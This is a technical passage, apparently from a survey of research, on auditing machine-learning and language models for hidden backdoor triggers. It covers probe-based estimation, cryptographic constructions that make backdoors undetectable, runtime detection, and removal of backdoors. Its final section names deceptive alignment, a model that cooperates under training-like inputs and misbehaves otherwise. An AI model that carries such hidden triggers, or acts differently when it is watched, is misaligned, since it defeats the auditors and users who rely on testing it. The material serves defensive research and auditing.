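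q = a₁ε′ + (1 − a₀)(1 − ε′) = γε′ + (1 − a₀)

of deployment inputs. Solving for ε′ gives (q − (1 − a₀))/γ.

Suppose a probe catches 90 per cent of triggering inputs and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the others, so γ is 0.85. At the branch where one prompt in five meets the bank's trigger, the probe flags 22 per cent of prompts. Subtracting the 5 per cent false-alarm rate and dividing by 0.85 gives the correct 20 per cent. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,000 deployment prompts are enough to estimate the trigger mass to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Halving γ quadruples the number of prompts needed.

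Srivastava's theorem extends the method to the expected loss. To estimate it to within r with failure probability η, it asks for

m ≥ (18/(γ²r²)) · ln(12/η)

samples from deployment and as many from the test distribution. For the same probe, tolerance and confidence, that is about 55,000 of each. The trigger mass doesn't appear in the formula, whereas it determines the cost of black-box testing with random prompts.

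The formula leaves out the trigger mass partly because r is an absolute error. An auditor who accepts an error of five percentage points can report a trigger mass of zero for any trigger that fires on fewer than 5 per cent of prompts. Distinguishing a trigger mass of one in a million from zero requires an r below one in a million. By the same inequality, that takes trillions of samples, compared with about 4.6 million when waiting for a bad output.

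The loss part of the proof also contains an error. Srivastava averages the losses on flagged and unflagged inputs separately and then corrects both averages for the probe's mistakes, but in general this correction is right only for a perfect probe. In the branch example, where a triggered answer has a loss of 1 and a normal one has a loss of 0, the corrected averages give an expected loss of about 0.13 instead of 0.2, however many deployment samples the auditor collects. A correct formula for the loss on triggering inputs divides by the trigger mass in the sample, so the estimate still depends on that mass and becomes unreliable when triggers are rare in the test data.

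An auditor who has deployment samples and can score the outputs doesn't need a probe to estimate the expected loss. Averaging the scores of about 740 samples gives the same accuracy and confidence as the theorem's 55,000. A probe is more useful when the outputs are hard to judge, as with code that may be insecure.

Both methods need samples from deployment, which an auditor usually doesn't have before release. Srivastava allows substitute data and shows that the added error is at most the difference in loss multiplied by the distance between the substitute and deployment distributions (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event). For the branch, that distance is about 0.2 or more if the substitute data contain almost no triggering prompts. The bound then allows an error as large as the harm the auditor is trying to measure.

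The auditor must also know the probe's accuracy in advance. Suppose the probe flags 5 per cent of prompts. If its false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, the estimated trigger mass is zero, but if the rate is 1 per cent and the probe catches 90 per cent of triggering inputs, the trigger mass is about 4.5 per cent. The auditor could measure the false-alarm rate on prompts known to be harmless. To measure how many triggering inputs the probe catches, the auditor would need a collection of them, and an auditor who had even one could already have identified the bank's trigger with 100 more queries. A developer could plant a known trigger in a similar model and test the probe there, but the auditor would then have to assume that the probe works equally well on the unknown trigger.

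## Cryptographic limits on detecting backdoors

An auditor who can read a model's weights may not need many queries. If the weights store a trigger in a recognisable form, such as a password, the auditor can read it and confirm it with one query. Cryptography can prevent this by letting whoever trains the model build a trigger that they can set off at will, but that nobody else can set off in any realistic amount of time, even with all the weights. The auditor then lacks computing time, and with enough of it could find a triggering input from the weights alone.

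### Functions that are hard to reverse

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The usual example is multiplying two large primes. A computer does it instantly, but no published method for ordinary computers can recover the primes from a 600-digit product in a reasonable time. Cryptographers call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial in the length of the input. A function is one-way if every efficient algorithm that tries to reverse it on a random input succeeds with negligible probability, one that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, so the theorems in this section rest on assumptions.

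In a digital signature scheme, the owner of a secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the public verification key can check the signature. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing valid signatures for many other messages. Any one-way function is enough to build such a scheme.

### A backdoor for any model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definitions of an undetectable backdoor. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company keeps a secret backdoor key, which lets it reverse the model's decision on any customer's application by changing a few details. It could sell this service to applicants.

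A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm that only submits queries can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. It is white-box undetectable if this also holds for algorithms that receive the full description of the model, including its weights. It is non-replicable if seeing altered inputs doesn't help someone who lacks the key make new ones.

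Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a message and part as a possible signature, and it changes its behaviour only when the signature is valid. An auditor would have to forge a valid signature to see any difference from the original model.

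Suppose that 744 of the 1,000 features in the earlier bank example form the message, the other 256 form the signature, and each message has exactly one valid signature. About 10²²⁴ inputs then trigger the policy, and setting the signature features to the right values makes any conversation trigger it. But only one input in 10⁷⁷ triggers it, so random testing won't find one.

A secret password of 256 features would be just as hard to find by queries alone, however much computing power the auditor had, so black-box undetectability doesn't need a cryptographic assumption. Signatures add protection in two other situations. An auditor who reads the weights can learn a stored password, but a verification key doesn't reveal any valid signature. An auditor who finds a triggering conversation in the bank's logs can reuse a password in any other conversation, but a signature is valid only for its own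 message.

An auditor with the weights may still notice the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't hide it in this construction. The check would be good evidence of a backdoor. With the verification key, the auditor could also predict whether the policy fires on any given input, which meets the standard of exact learning, but still couldn't produce an input that makes the model misbehave.

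Fine-tuning the model may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any neural network can be converted into one that gives the same outputs but doesn't change at all under gradient descent, the standard training method. The converted network is similar in size, with one extra layer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would look normal to someone who inspects it.

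### When the auditor can compute the trigger

Srivastava uses a trapdoor one-way function f, which is infeasible to reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. Each input contains two strings, x and π, and the hidden policy fires when f(π) = x. If both strings have 256 bits and the auditor draws them at random, the trigger mass is 2^−256. Whoever runs the model in deployment can raise the trigger mass to 1 by using the trapdoor to find a matching π for every x. By the theorem, no efficient auditor can tell this model from a safe one with more than negligible advantage.

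The theorem requires that the auditor cannot compute f. Otherwise the auditor could pick any π, compute x = f(π) and submit the pair, which would trigger the policy without inverting f. Srivastava calls this condition essential. It excludes auditors who can extract f from the weights, so the theorem applies only to black-box audits.

The proof also has a gap, because a function can be hard to reverse and still have some predictable values. The RSA trapdoor function, for example, maps 1 to 1 under every key, so an auditor can trigger the policy by submitting the pair (1, 1) without knowing the key. The theorem also needs the assumption that the auditor cannot guess any value of f.

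Replacing the trapdoor function with a signature scheme solves both problems. Being able to check signatures doesn't help an auditor produce one, and the definition of a secure scheme rules out forgery on any message, including special cases like 1. Whoever runs the model could sign every real input. The policy would then always fire in deployment, but an auditor who knows how to compute the trigger still couldn't set it off. This version needs only one-way functions, a weaker assumption than trapdoor functions.

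### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

Goldwasser and colleagues study white-box undetectability in a narrow class of networks with one hidden layer. The training procedure, called random Fourier features, draws the hidden layer's weights at random and never changes them. It fits only the weights that combine the hidden layer's values into an output. A malicious trainer follows this procedure on the correct data but replaces the random draws with numbers that contain a secret pattern. Adding the secret to any input then reverses the model's decision.

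If an auditor had an efficient test for this backdoor, anyone could use it to check whether a list of numbers was truly random or contained a secret pattern. They would use the numbers as the hidden layer, run the rest of the training, and apply the test to the result. But this check would solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is to decide whether points from a bell-shaped distribution bunch together at regular intervals along a secret direction. In 2021, Joan Bruna and colleagues proved that this problem is at least as hard as finding fairly short vectors in arbitrary lattices.

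A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a short vector is a short step from one grid point to another. If finding such steps is infeasible, so is detecting the backdoor, whatever method the auditor applies to the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks of ReLUs, another common type of artificial neuron. It relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a few features that vary together among many noisy ones.

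Checking the training process doesn't necessarily reveal a backdoor. The trainer could prove to the bank that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still have planted one by tampering only with the random numbers. To prevent this, the bank would have to supply those numbers itself, require proof that the trainer drew them honestly, or have several independent parties generate them together.

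Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. The backdoor may also give its owner little advantage over outsiders, although the tampering would remain undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the backdoor needs much smaller changes than those that naturally fool a classifier, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find changes that work even better.

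### Hidden collisions in deep networks

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result for deep networks in which the owner does have a large advantage. Their networks must satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer is a matrix of random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. It compresses n input features into m values, with m much smaller than n, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by too much. They can otherwise be trained freely.
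- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The backdoor is a secret vector z. Adding z to any input x gives a different input that the model maps to almost the same output. The paper calls such a pair an invariance-based adversarial example. In a test with pictures of clothing, the model's internal representation of an altered ankle boot was much closer to the original boot's than to another boot's.

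This model treats two inputs alike when it should tell them apart. No condition switches it to a different behaviour, so this isn't a hidden conditional policy in the usual sense. But if the bank used such a network to compare payments with known frauds, the owner of z might still be able to make a harmless payment look fraudulent.

To measure the owner's advantage, Bogdanov and colleagues compare how close together two outputs can be. The strength of the backdoor is the smallest distance that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest distance that the owner gets by adding z. If β is the most that the later layers can distort distances, the strength is at least of order

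2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)),

ignoring smaller factors. If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰.

Outsiders can't efficiently find collisions, which are pairs of inputs with nearly equal outputs. Because of the limits on the later layers, two such inputs must already be nearly equal after the first layer. Their difference is then a list of small whole numbers that the random matrix maps almost to zero. Finding such a list is as hard as solving lattice problems in the worst case, so an efficient way to find collisions would also solve those problems.

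The backdoor is hard to detect because a malicious trainer's matrix looks almost exactly like an honest one. Nearly every random matrix of this shape has many vectors like z, so an honestly trained model has the same weakness, but nobody can find the vectors needed to exploit it. A malicious trainer knows one because they generate it together with the matrix. The auditor is trying to learn whether the trainer knows such a vector, and the weights contain almost no information about that.

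The probability distributions of the honest and backdoored models differ by at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This limit applies even to auditors with unlimited computing power, so the paper calls the backdoor statistically undetectable. The difference is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. An auditor can test for a backdoor by adding up the squares of the numbers in the first layer, since the total tends to be slightly lower in a backdoored model. With a million features compressed to a thousand values, the best cut-off for this total would flag backdoored models about 0.9 percentage points more often than honest ones. If a trainer backdoored either all of its models or none, the auditor would need about 22,000 of them to keep the false-positive and false-negative rates at 5 per cent.

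### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of models, but only if the developer obfuscates them. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation makes this precise by requiring that, if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from.

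Kalavasis and colleagues assume that honest developers train a model by any method and obfuscate it before release, for instance to protect trade secrets or private training data. Under this assumption, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, a malicious developer can plant a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

The guarantee of obfuscation covers only models that compute the same function, and a backdoored model and a clean one compute different functions. The usual proof therefore compares both to a third model, whose trigger requires a secret matching a stored random string that has no matching secret. This trigger can never fire, so the third model computes the same function as the clean one, and their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. The backdoored model differs from the third only in that its stored string has a matching secret.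 One-way functions can be used to generate such strings so that no efficient algorithm can tell them from random ones. An efficient auditor therefore can't tell the obfuscated backdoored model from the obfuscated third model, and so can't tell it from the obfuscated clean one.

The theorem depends on honest models being obfuscated too. An auditor can avoid the problem by refusing to approve any obfuscated model, but some developers would then have to reveal what they wanted to protect. Bogdanov and colleagues also object that known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too inefficient to use in practice.

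Kalavasis and colleagues extend their approach to language models, where the key has to be hidden in ordinary-looking text. This also assumes that a suitable method of hiding messages in text exists. A proof covered in the next section also uses obfuscation to show that no efficient method can screen the individual inputs of every possible circuit while the circuit runs.

### The assumptions after November 2026

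On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm applies to structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularities make encryption more efficient. For a structured lattice of fixed rank built from components of size n, the algorithm takes time n^(O(log n)), which is far less than exponential. Aaronson concludes in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that two standard problems on such lattices, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers.

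The theorems on random Fourier features and hidden collisions rely on the hardness of worst-case problems on arbitrary lattices, including unstructured ones. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream systems based on either structured or unstructured lattices. Other results in the same release strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. New attacks on structured lattices by ordinary computers use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but they are only slightly faster than exponential.

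| Backdoor | Who cannot detect it | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check in any model (Goldwasser and colleagues) | efficient auditors who see only outputs | one-way functions | stands if any one-way function exists |
| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | efficient auditors with the weights | unstructured lattice problems are hard | no better attack reported |
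| Random ReLU features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | efficient auditors with the weights | sparse PCA is hard | not a lattice problem |
| Obfuscated networks (Kalavasis and colleagues) | efficient auditors with the weights | one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation | outside CIRG's assessment |
| Hidden collisions (Bogdanov and colleagues) | any auditor, apart from a small advantage | none for hiding it; unstructured lattice problems for keeping outsiders from finding collisions | no better attack reported |

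If someone found a fast method for solving unstructured lattice problems, the proof for random Fourier features would fail, but auditors wouldn't necessarily be able to detect the backdoor. The proof turns a detector into a method for solving lattice problems, and it may not be possible to turn such a method into a detector. The collisions of Bogdanov and colleagues would remain just as hard to detect in the weights, because that part of the theorem doesn't depend on any assumption about computing time.

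*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the new algorithm becomes faster than older attacks only for lattices with far larger components than those in use. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the current US standards this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The backdoor theorems also describe what happens as sizes grow, so they don't give the number of years an auditor would need to find a backdoor in a particular network.

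The security of individual signature schemes is less certain. In early December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". A British official confirmed that the discovery was valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice results, but wouldn't name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). A backdoor based on one of those algorithms might be open to forgery. The general theorem would still hold, because a trainer could use any other secure scheme.

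In July, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic method and were not expected to. That expectation was part of their case for trusting the assumptions, and it now seems much less reliable.

### Deliberate and accidental triggers

All of these theorems concern a trainer who plants a backdoor on purpose. They don't show that ordinary training produces triggers of this kind. If the bank's model had learned by accident to misbehave when its input showed no signs of a test, there would be no secret key and no reason to expect the trigger to involve a problem that is hard to reverse. An auditor might still need a great many queries to find it, for the reasons given in earlier sections, but cryptography wouldn't stop anyone from finding it in the weights.

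A model also seems unlikely to learn a signature check from its training data. Bogdanov and colleagues note that cryptography almost always results from careful design, that small changes can destroy its security, and that its exact arithmetic is hard to express in networks trained on noisy data. The hidden collisions are an exception, because they occur in networks of the right shape even without a malicious trainer. But in that case nobody knows the secret vector needed to use them.

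Someone who can only add examples to the training data also has less power than the trainer in these theorems. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted this way would usually be detectable with white-box access, because existing statistical methods can find traces of them.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that users of a model from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. This is right if the user wants a guarantee against every possible trainer. Some real backdoors may still be detectable, though, because the white-box theorems apply only to models that have an unusual architecture or are obfuscated. Most developers of large language models don't freeze a random first layer or release obfuscated models, so an auditor could treat either as a warning sign.

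However, a malicious trainer may not need a proof. The theorems cover every efficient detection method, including those not yet invented, but a real backdoor only has to evade auditors' current tools. Informal obfuscation, which makes a network hard to understand but has no mathematical guarantee, might be enough. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether such methods could make their approach practical, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that some versions of the signature check might be hard to spot in the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues also cite two recent constructions for image classifiers. One is supported by a proof based on sparse PCA and by extensive experiments, and the other withstood several existing defences in tests.

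This is a reason not to rely on a clean result from current white-box tools when the trainer is a suspect. But a backdoor that hasn't been proven undetectable can become detectable when someone develops a better tool, so an auditor who keeps a copy of the weights can test them again later.

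## Checking a single input while the model runs

An auditor who can't find a trigger in advance may still be able to catch someone using it. Runtime detection means deciding whether a given input is a triggering input. The bank could then hold back that request without knowing the rest of the trigger.

Checking each input as the model runs can be much easier than searching for a trigger, because whoever sets off the policy has to supply a triggering input. With the signature backdoor, for example, an auditor who has the verification key can recognise a triggering input but can't produce one.

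If bad outputs are easy to recognise, runtime detection only requires reading the output. Detection is harder when wrong answers look like right ones. Suppose the bank's model only answers whether to approve a payment, and nobody can tell a wrong approval from a right one by looking at it.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes this task as a game. The game starts with a known class of functions with yes/no outputs and a defender whose method the attacker knows.

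1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from the distribution produces an input x*, which will be the triggering input.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on at most a share ε of inputs from the distribution.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with x*. The defender also gets the function's full description and can draw random examples labelled by that function.
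5. The defender accepts or rejects, and wins by accepting f or rejecting f*.

Here ε is an upper limit on the trigger mass. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The attacker has to commit to f before seeing x*. Christiano and colleagues show why, using the class of functions that answer "yes" on exactly one input. If the attacker could see x* first, they could choose an f that answers "yes" only on x* and an f* that answers "yes" only on some other random input. In effect, f* would remove an existing backdoor instead of adding one. Whichever function the defender received, it would answer "yes" on one random input and "no" on the unrelated input being checked, so the defender couldn't tell the two cases apart even with unlimited computing power.

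In the actual game, f almost certainly outputs "no" on the random input x*, so f* must output "yes" on it. A defender who rejects every input that gets a "yes" therefore wins almost always. A false alarm happens only if a random input is the one input on which f outputs "yes", which has probability 2^−n under the uniform distribution.

### Learning from small samples and voting

The best performance a defender with unlimited computing power can achieve depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the size d of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The single-input functions have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them outputs "yes" on more than one input. Parities of 1,000 features have a VC dimension of 1,000, because a suitable secret list can produce any pattern of outputs on the 1,000 inputs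 that each contain a single feature.

Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε. No defender can guarantee a probability above the larger of 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 and one half. The defender can therefore win reliably if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d.

The defender predicts what the original function would answer on the given input, and rejects the input if the given function answers differently. This is difficult because all the examples come from the given function, which may be the backdoored one. A large sample would probably include other triggering inputs, so the defender would learn the hidden policy too, but a small sample may not contain enough information to learn the original function.

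The defender therefore draws many separate samples of about 1/(5ε) examples each. At least four in five of these samples contain no input on which f and f* disagree. The defender predicts from each sample and takes a majority vote. A predictor by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, given m − 1 clean examples, is wrong on a random input with probability at most d/m, so the method works if 1/(5ε) is much larger than d.

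For example, let d be 100 and ε one in a million. Each sample has 200,000 examples, and about 18 per cent of the samples contain a disagreement. With 2,000 votes, the proof guarantees that the defender wins with a probability of more than 99.8 per cent. This takes 400 million runs of the model. Random testing would find such a trigger with 99 per cent probability in about 4.6 million runs, but only if the auditor recognises a bad output. The voting method does not require anyone to judge outputs. If the learner returns a complete function for each sample, the defender can train these functions once and reuse them for every later input.

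When ε is not small compared with 1/d, the attacker can use a set of inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible. The attacker picks a random pattern as the original function and reverses its answer on x*. The result is also a random pattern, so the defender cannot tell whether the function has been changed.

A rarer trigger is harder to find by testing but easier to detect while the model runs, because the defender can draw more examples without encountering it. But for neural networks, the theorem covers only extremely rare triggers. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. If d is eight billion, a 99 per cent guarantee requires a trigger mass below about one in 12 trillion.

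The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues began this work, notes that such bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks. Networks often learn from far fewer examples than the theory requires, and a defence based on learning would also need fewer. ARC also argues that ordinary training would tend to remove a hidden policy with a larger trigger mass, because the policy would cause frequent errors on the training data. That argument doesn't apply to a backdoor planted on purpose.

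Christiano and colleagues also give a method in which the defender picks a random function from the class instead of learning a new one from scratch, then compares its answer with the given function's. The probability of picking a function falls exponentially as its disagreement with the given function grows. One draw is enough, and for a suitable starting distribution the guarantee is weaker only by a logarithmic factor. They suggest approximating this in neural networks by adding random noise to the weights, which would take much less computation than training thousands of new models.

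### Defenders with limited computing time

The Haussler–Littlestone–Warmuth predictor takes exponential time. If an efficient PAC learner exists for the class, the defender can use it instead, and the rest of the method stays the same. So every efficiently PAC-learnable class is efficiently defendable, as long as ε is below one divided by some polynomial.

The converse is false, because a defender can win on a class that no efficient learner can learn. Christiano and colleagues take a class of 2^n random functions and assume that everyone can look up their values. No efficient learner can predict a random function, but any two functions in the class almost certainly disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore has no valid f*, and the defender wins by always accepting.

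In a less trivial version, each function's description can also include one exceptional input and a special answer for it. The attacker can now insert a backdoor, but the defender only has to read the description and check whether the given input is the exception. The paper calls these examples contrived and leaves open whether any natural class is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

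For polynomial-size circuits, which can express almost any practical program, efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The attacker can also make a second key that gives the correct output on every input except x* and doesn't reveal the output there.

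The original function f is an obfuscated program containing the full key. The backdoored function f* is an obfuscated program containing the damaged key and a stored wrong answer for x*. To show that f and f* look alike, the proof compares both with a third program, which has the damaged key and the right answer for x*. The third program computes the same function as f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in the stored answer, which is one bit, and no efficient defender can tell whether that bit is right without the full key.

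The defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing, even though f* is wrong on just one input in 2^n. With unlimited computing power, the defender would almost always win, because polynomial-size circuits have polynomial VC dimension.

This attacker writes the program directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker can't achieve the same protection if the trigger affects training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training then takes examples labelled "triggering" or "not triggering" and produces a model that can tell the two apart, so it can't install a trigger that no efficient method can learn from examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and use the new model as a runtime detector.

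The weak point of this result is that the defender's labelled examples must include representative triggering inputs, and an auditor usually has none. Kaneko treats obtaining the examples as a separate problem and suggests finding them by red-teaming and analysing past incidents.

*Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* describes a defence for polynomial-size circuits in a changed version of the game, where the defender still runs in polynomial time but has a helper with unlimited computing power who may lie. The defender first queries a trusted function on random inputs. Nearly all circuits of the given size that match those answers also agree with the trusted function on most other inputs. For each new input, the helper must prove that enough of these circuits give the same answer as the model, using a protocol that almost always exposes false claims. If the helper can't, the defender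 flags the input.

Besides having the helper, this defender can query the trusted function directly before deployment, whereas in Christiano and colleagues' game all examples come from the suspect model. The triggering input must still be random, and the helper has to do an enormous computation for every input the model receives.

### Flagging deep leaves

For decision trees, a much simpler defence works on uniformly random inputs. The defender runs the tree on the input, counts the different features tested along the path, and flags the input if the count is too high.

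Suppose a clean tree has at most 1,024 (2^10) leaves, and the defender flags any input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or deeper. A uniformly random input reaches any particular leaf that deep with probability at most 2^−20. Since there are at most 2^10 such leaves, the defender flags a random input with probability at most 2^−10, or one in 1,024.

The same bound helps show that the defender catches the trigger. With probability at least 1,023/1,024, the random x* reaches a leaf at depth 19 or less in the original tree. If it also reached a leaf at depth 19 or less in the backdoored tree, the two paths together would test at most 38 features. At least a 2^−38 share of inputs would then follow both paths, and the trees would disagree on all of them. A trigger mass below 2^−38, or about one in 275 billion, rules this out, so the backdoored leaf must be at depth 20 or more, and the defender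 flags x*.

A trigger with 40 literals takes trillions of queries to rule out in advance, but it is rare enough for this check. If the original tree decides a triggering input within 19 tests, the defender can flag that input after running the backdoored tree once. The bank's ten-literal trigger is too common for this threshold, because its leaf may be only ten tests deep. Lowering the threshold to ten wouldn't help, because all the leaves of a 1,024-leaf tree can be at that depth, and the defender would then flag every input.

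This defence relies on how the tree computes its answer, since a policy that fires very rarely has to check many features first. It needs no queries on other inputs, and the defender never has to find out what the original tree would have answered. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic. Learning a tree takes many examples or queries, so for trees, defence is much faster than learning.

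In real conversations, depth is a poor measure of rarity. If the features are independent and have the frequencies used earlier, only one conversation in 500 reaches the leaf of a path that tests just for Portuguese and the subsidiary. For independent features with known frequencies, the defender can multiply the probabilities along the path instead of counting tests, and the proof still works. The proof fails when features are correlated, because two paths that are each common may then almost never occur together.

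### A formula that hides a rare event

One could try to extend this idea to Boolean formulas, which combine features through AND and OR gates. The defender would record the values that enter each gate and flag an input if any gate receives a combination that is rare on random inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this method.

The original function is f = xₙ₋₁xₙ, where writing features side by side means AND. The backdoored version is

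f* = (…((x₁ ∨ xₙx₂)x₂ ∨ xₙx₃)x₃ ∨ … ∨ xₙxₙ₋₁)xₙ₋₁,

where ∨ means OR. This formula goes through the features in order and carries a single bit from step to step. If feature n is present, the bit after each step equals the feature just read, so the final output is xₙ₋₁, the same as for f. If feature n is absent, the bit stays 1 only as long as every feature so far has been present. The two functions therefore disagree on just one input, which has every feature except the last.

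On that input, no gate receives an unusual combination of values. Feature n is present in half of all random inputs, and in those the carried bit is 1 about half the time. Every gate therefore receives each possible combination on at least one in eight random inputs. The bit rarely remains 1 through hundreds of steps while feature n is absent, and the defender can't see this happen by looking at each gate separately.

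The equivalent formula x₁x₂…xₙ₋₁ ∨ xₙxₙ₋₁ makes the trigger obvious. Its first part is true on only one random input in 2^(n−1), so the defender would flag any input that makes it true. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence could rewrite formulas before checking them, but they don't have a general method.

They also ask whether any efficient defence exists for polynomial-size formulas or, equivalently, for polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth. If a standard problem related to RSA encryption is hard, this class can't be PAC-learned efficiently, so the defender couldn't rely on learning. It isn't clear that such shallow circuits can support the obfuscation used in the impossibility proof for larger ones. The question still appears to be open.

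### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to make it harmless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

The starting point is a program that adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute x + y reliably without finding out where the errors are, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three steps are correct together at least about 55 per cent of the time, so repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right sum.

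Goldwasser and colleagues call a defence secure if its result is essentially the same whichever sufficiently accurate model the attacker supplies, so that the attacker has no influence over individual answers. The defender first checks the model's overall accuracy on random labelled examples. The security guarantee also depends on the right answers following a simple pattern.

One of their methods produces a complete clean model when the right answers are close to a junta or a shallow decision tree and inputs are uniformly random. The defender queries the suspect model with the Fourier search described earlier to find its large coefficients. Because the model is accurate overall, a backdoor can't hide any of the coefficients that matter. The defender then estimates their values from trusted examples and discards the suspect model. The estimates are reliable because they come from trusted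 data, and the queries avoid the slow search for relevant features that trusted data alone would require.

For juntas of about log n features, the suspect model may be wrong on at most about one input in n², ignoring constant factors. With the bank's 1,000 features, that limit is about one in a million. A hidden policy with ten literals changes the answer on one in 1,024 uniformly random inputs, so the model would fail the initial accuracy check.

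If the right answers are close to a linear function, such as a credit score that adds up weighted features, the defender can clean a single answer without building a new model. The defender picks two random points on a straight line through the given input and uses the model's scores there to estimate the input's score by linear extrapolation. The median of repeated estimates is the clean score. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of features, and the defender needs no trusted examples for this step.

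Randomised smoothing, an existing defence, averages the model's answers on inputs close to the given one. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's answers on all of those nearby inputs, which barely reduces its overall accuracy. In Goldwasser and colleagues' method, each of the two points is uniformly distributed over the input space, so the attacker would have to corrupt the answers on a large share of all inputs to affect the result.

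The method loses precision because it can multiply the model's error by 20n, where n is the number of features. For the final score to be within 0.1 of the right one, a model with 1,000 features must be accurate to within 0.000005 on most inputs. A refined version reduces the growth in error to about n^0.9 if the noise in the true scores is not malicious, and it prevents the attacker from shifting the average score. The method also works for polynomials of degree d, using d + 1 points on each line, but the error can then grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d, which is about 16 million for d = 2 and 1,000 features.

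These methods assume that the attacker can choose the input but can't control the real-world distribution or the right answers. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker chooses the distribution and the original function, but the input is drawn at random. Goldwasser and colleagues' defender also needs only black-box access and doesn't have to recover the original function's exact answer.

Some theory suggests that a defender gains an advantage by waiting for the input. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task with many valid answers per question. Under cryptographic assumptions, a defender on this task who trains on about K examples and draws about √K more after seeing the attack can withstand attackers who have about K examples. If the defender instead publishes a fixed model trained on about K examples,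 an attacker with only about √K, up to logarithmic factors, can defeat it. The result concerns inputs designed to fool an honest model, so it doesn't directly cover planted triggers.

Removal is most attractive when detection fails. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a backdoor for image classifiers that worked on at least 93 per cent of attempts in nine configurations, while three detectors did little better than guessing. It recommends that future work prioritise defences that neutralise backdoors without identifying them. But nobody has shown that a language model's right answers are close to a junta, a shallow tree or a low-degree polynomial.

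### Policies that arise in training

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model learns to cooperate when its input shows signs of training and to misbehave otherwise. They doubt that their defence by learning and voting would work against it, because the triggering inputs wouldn't be random.

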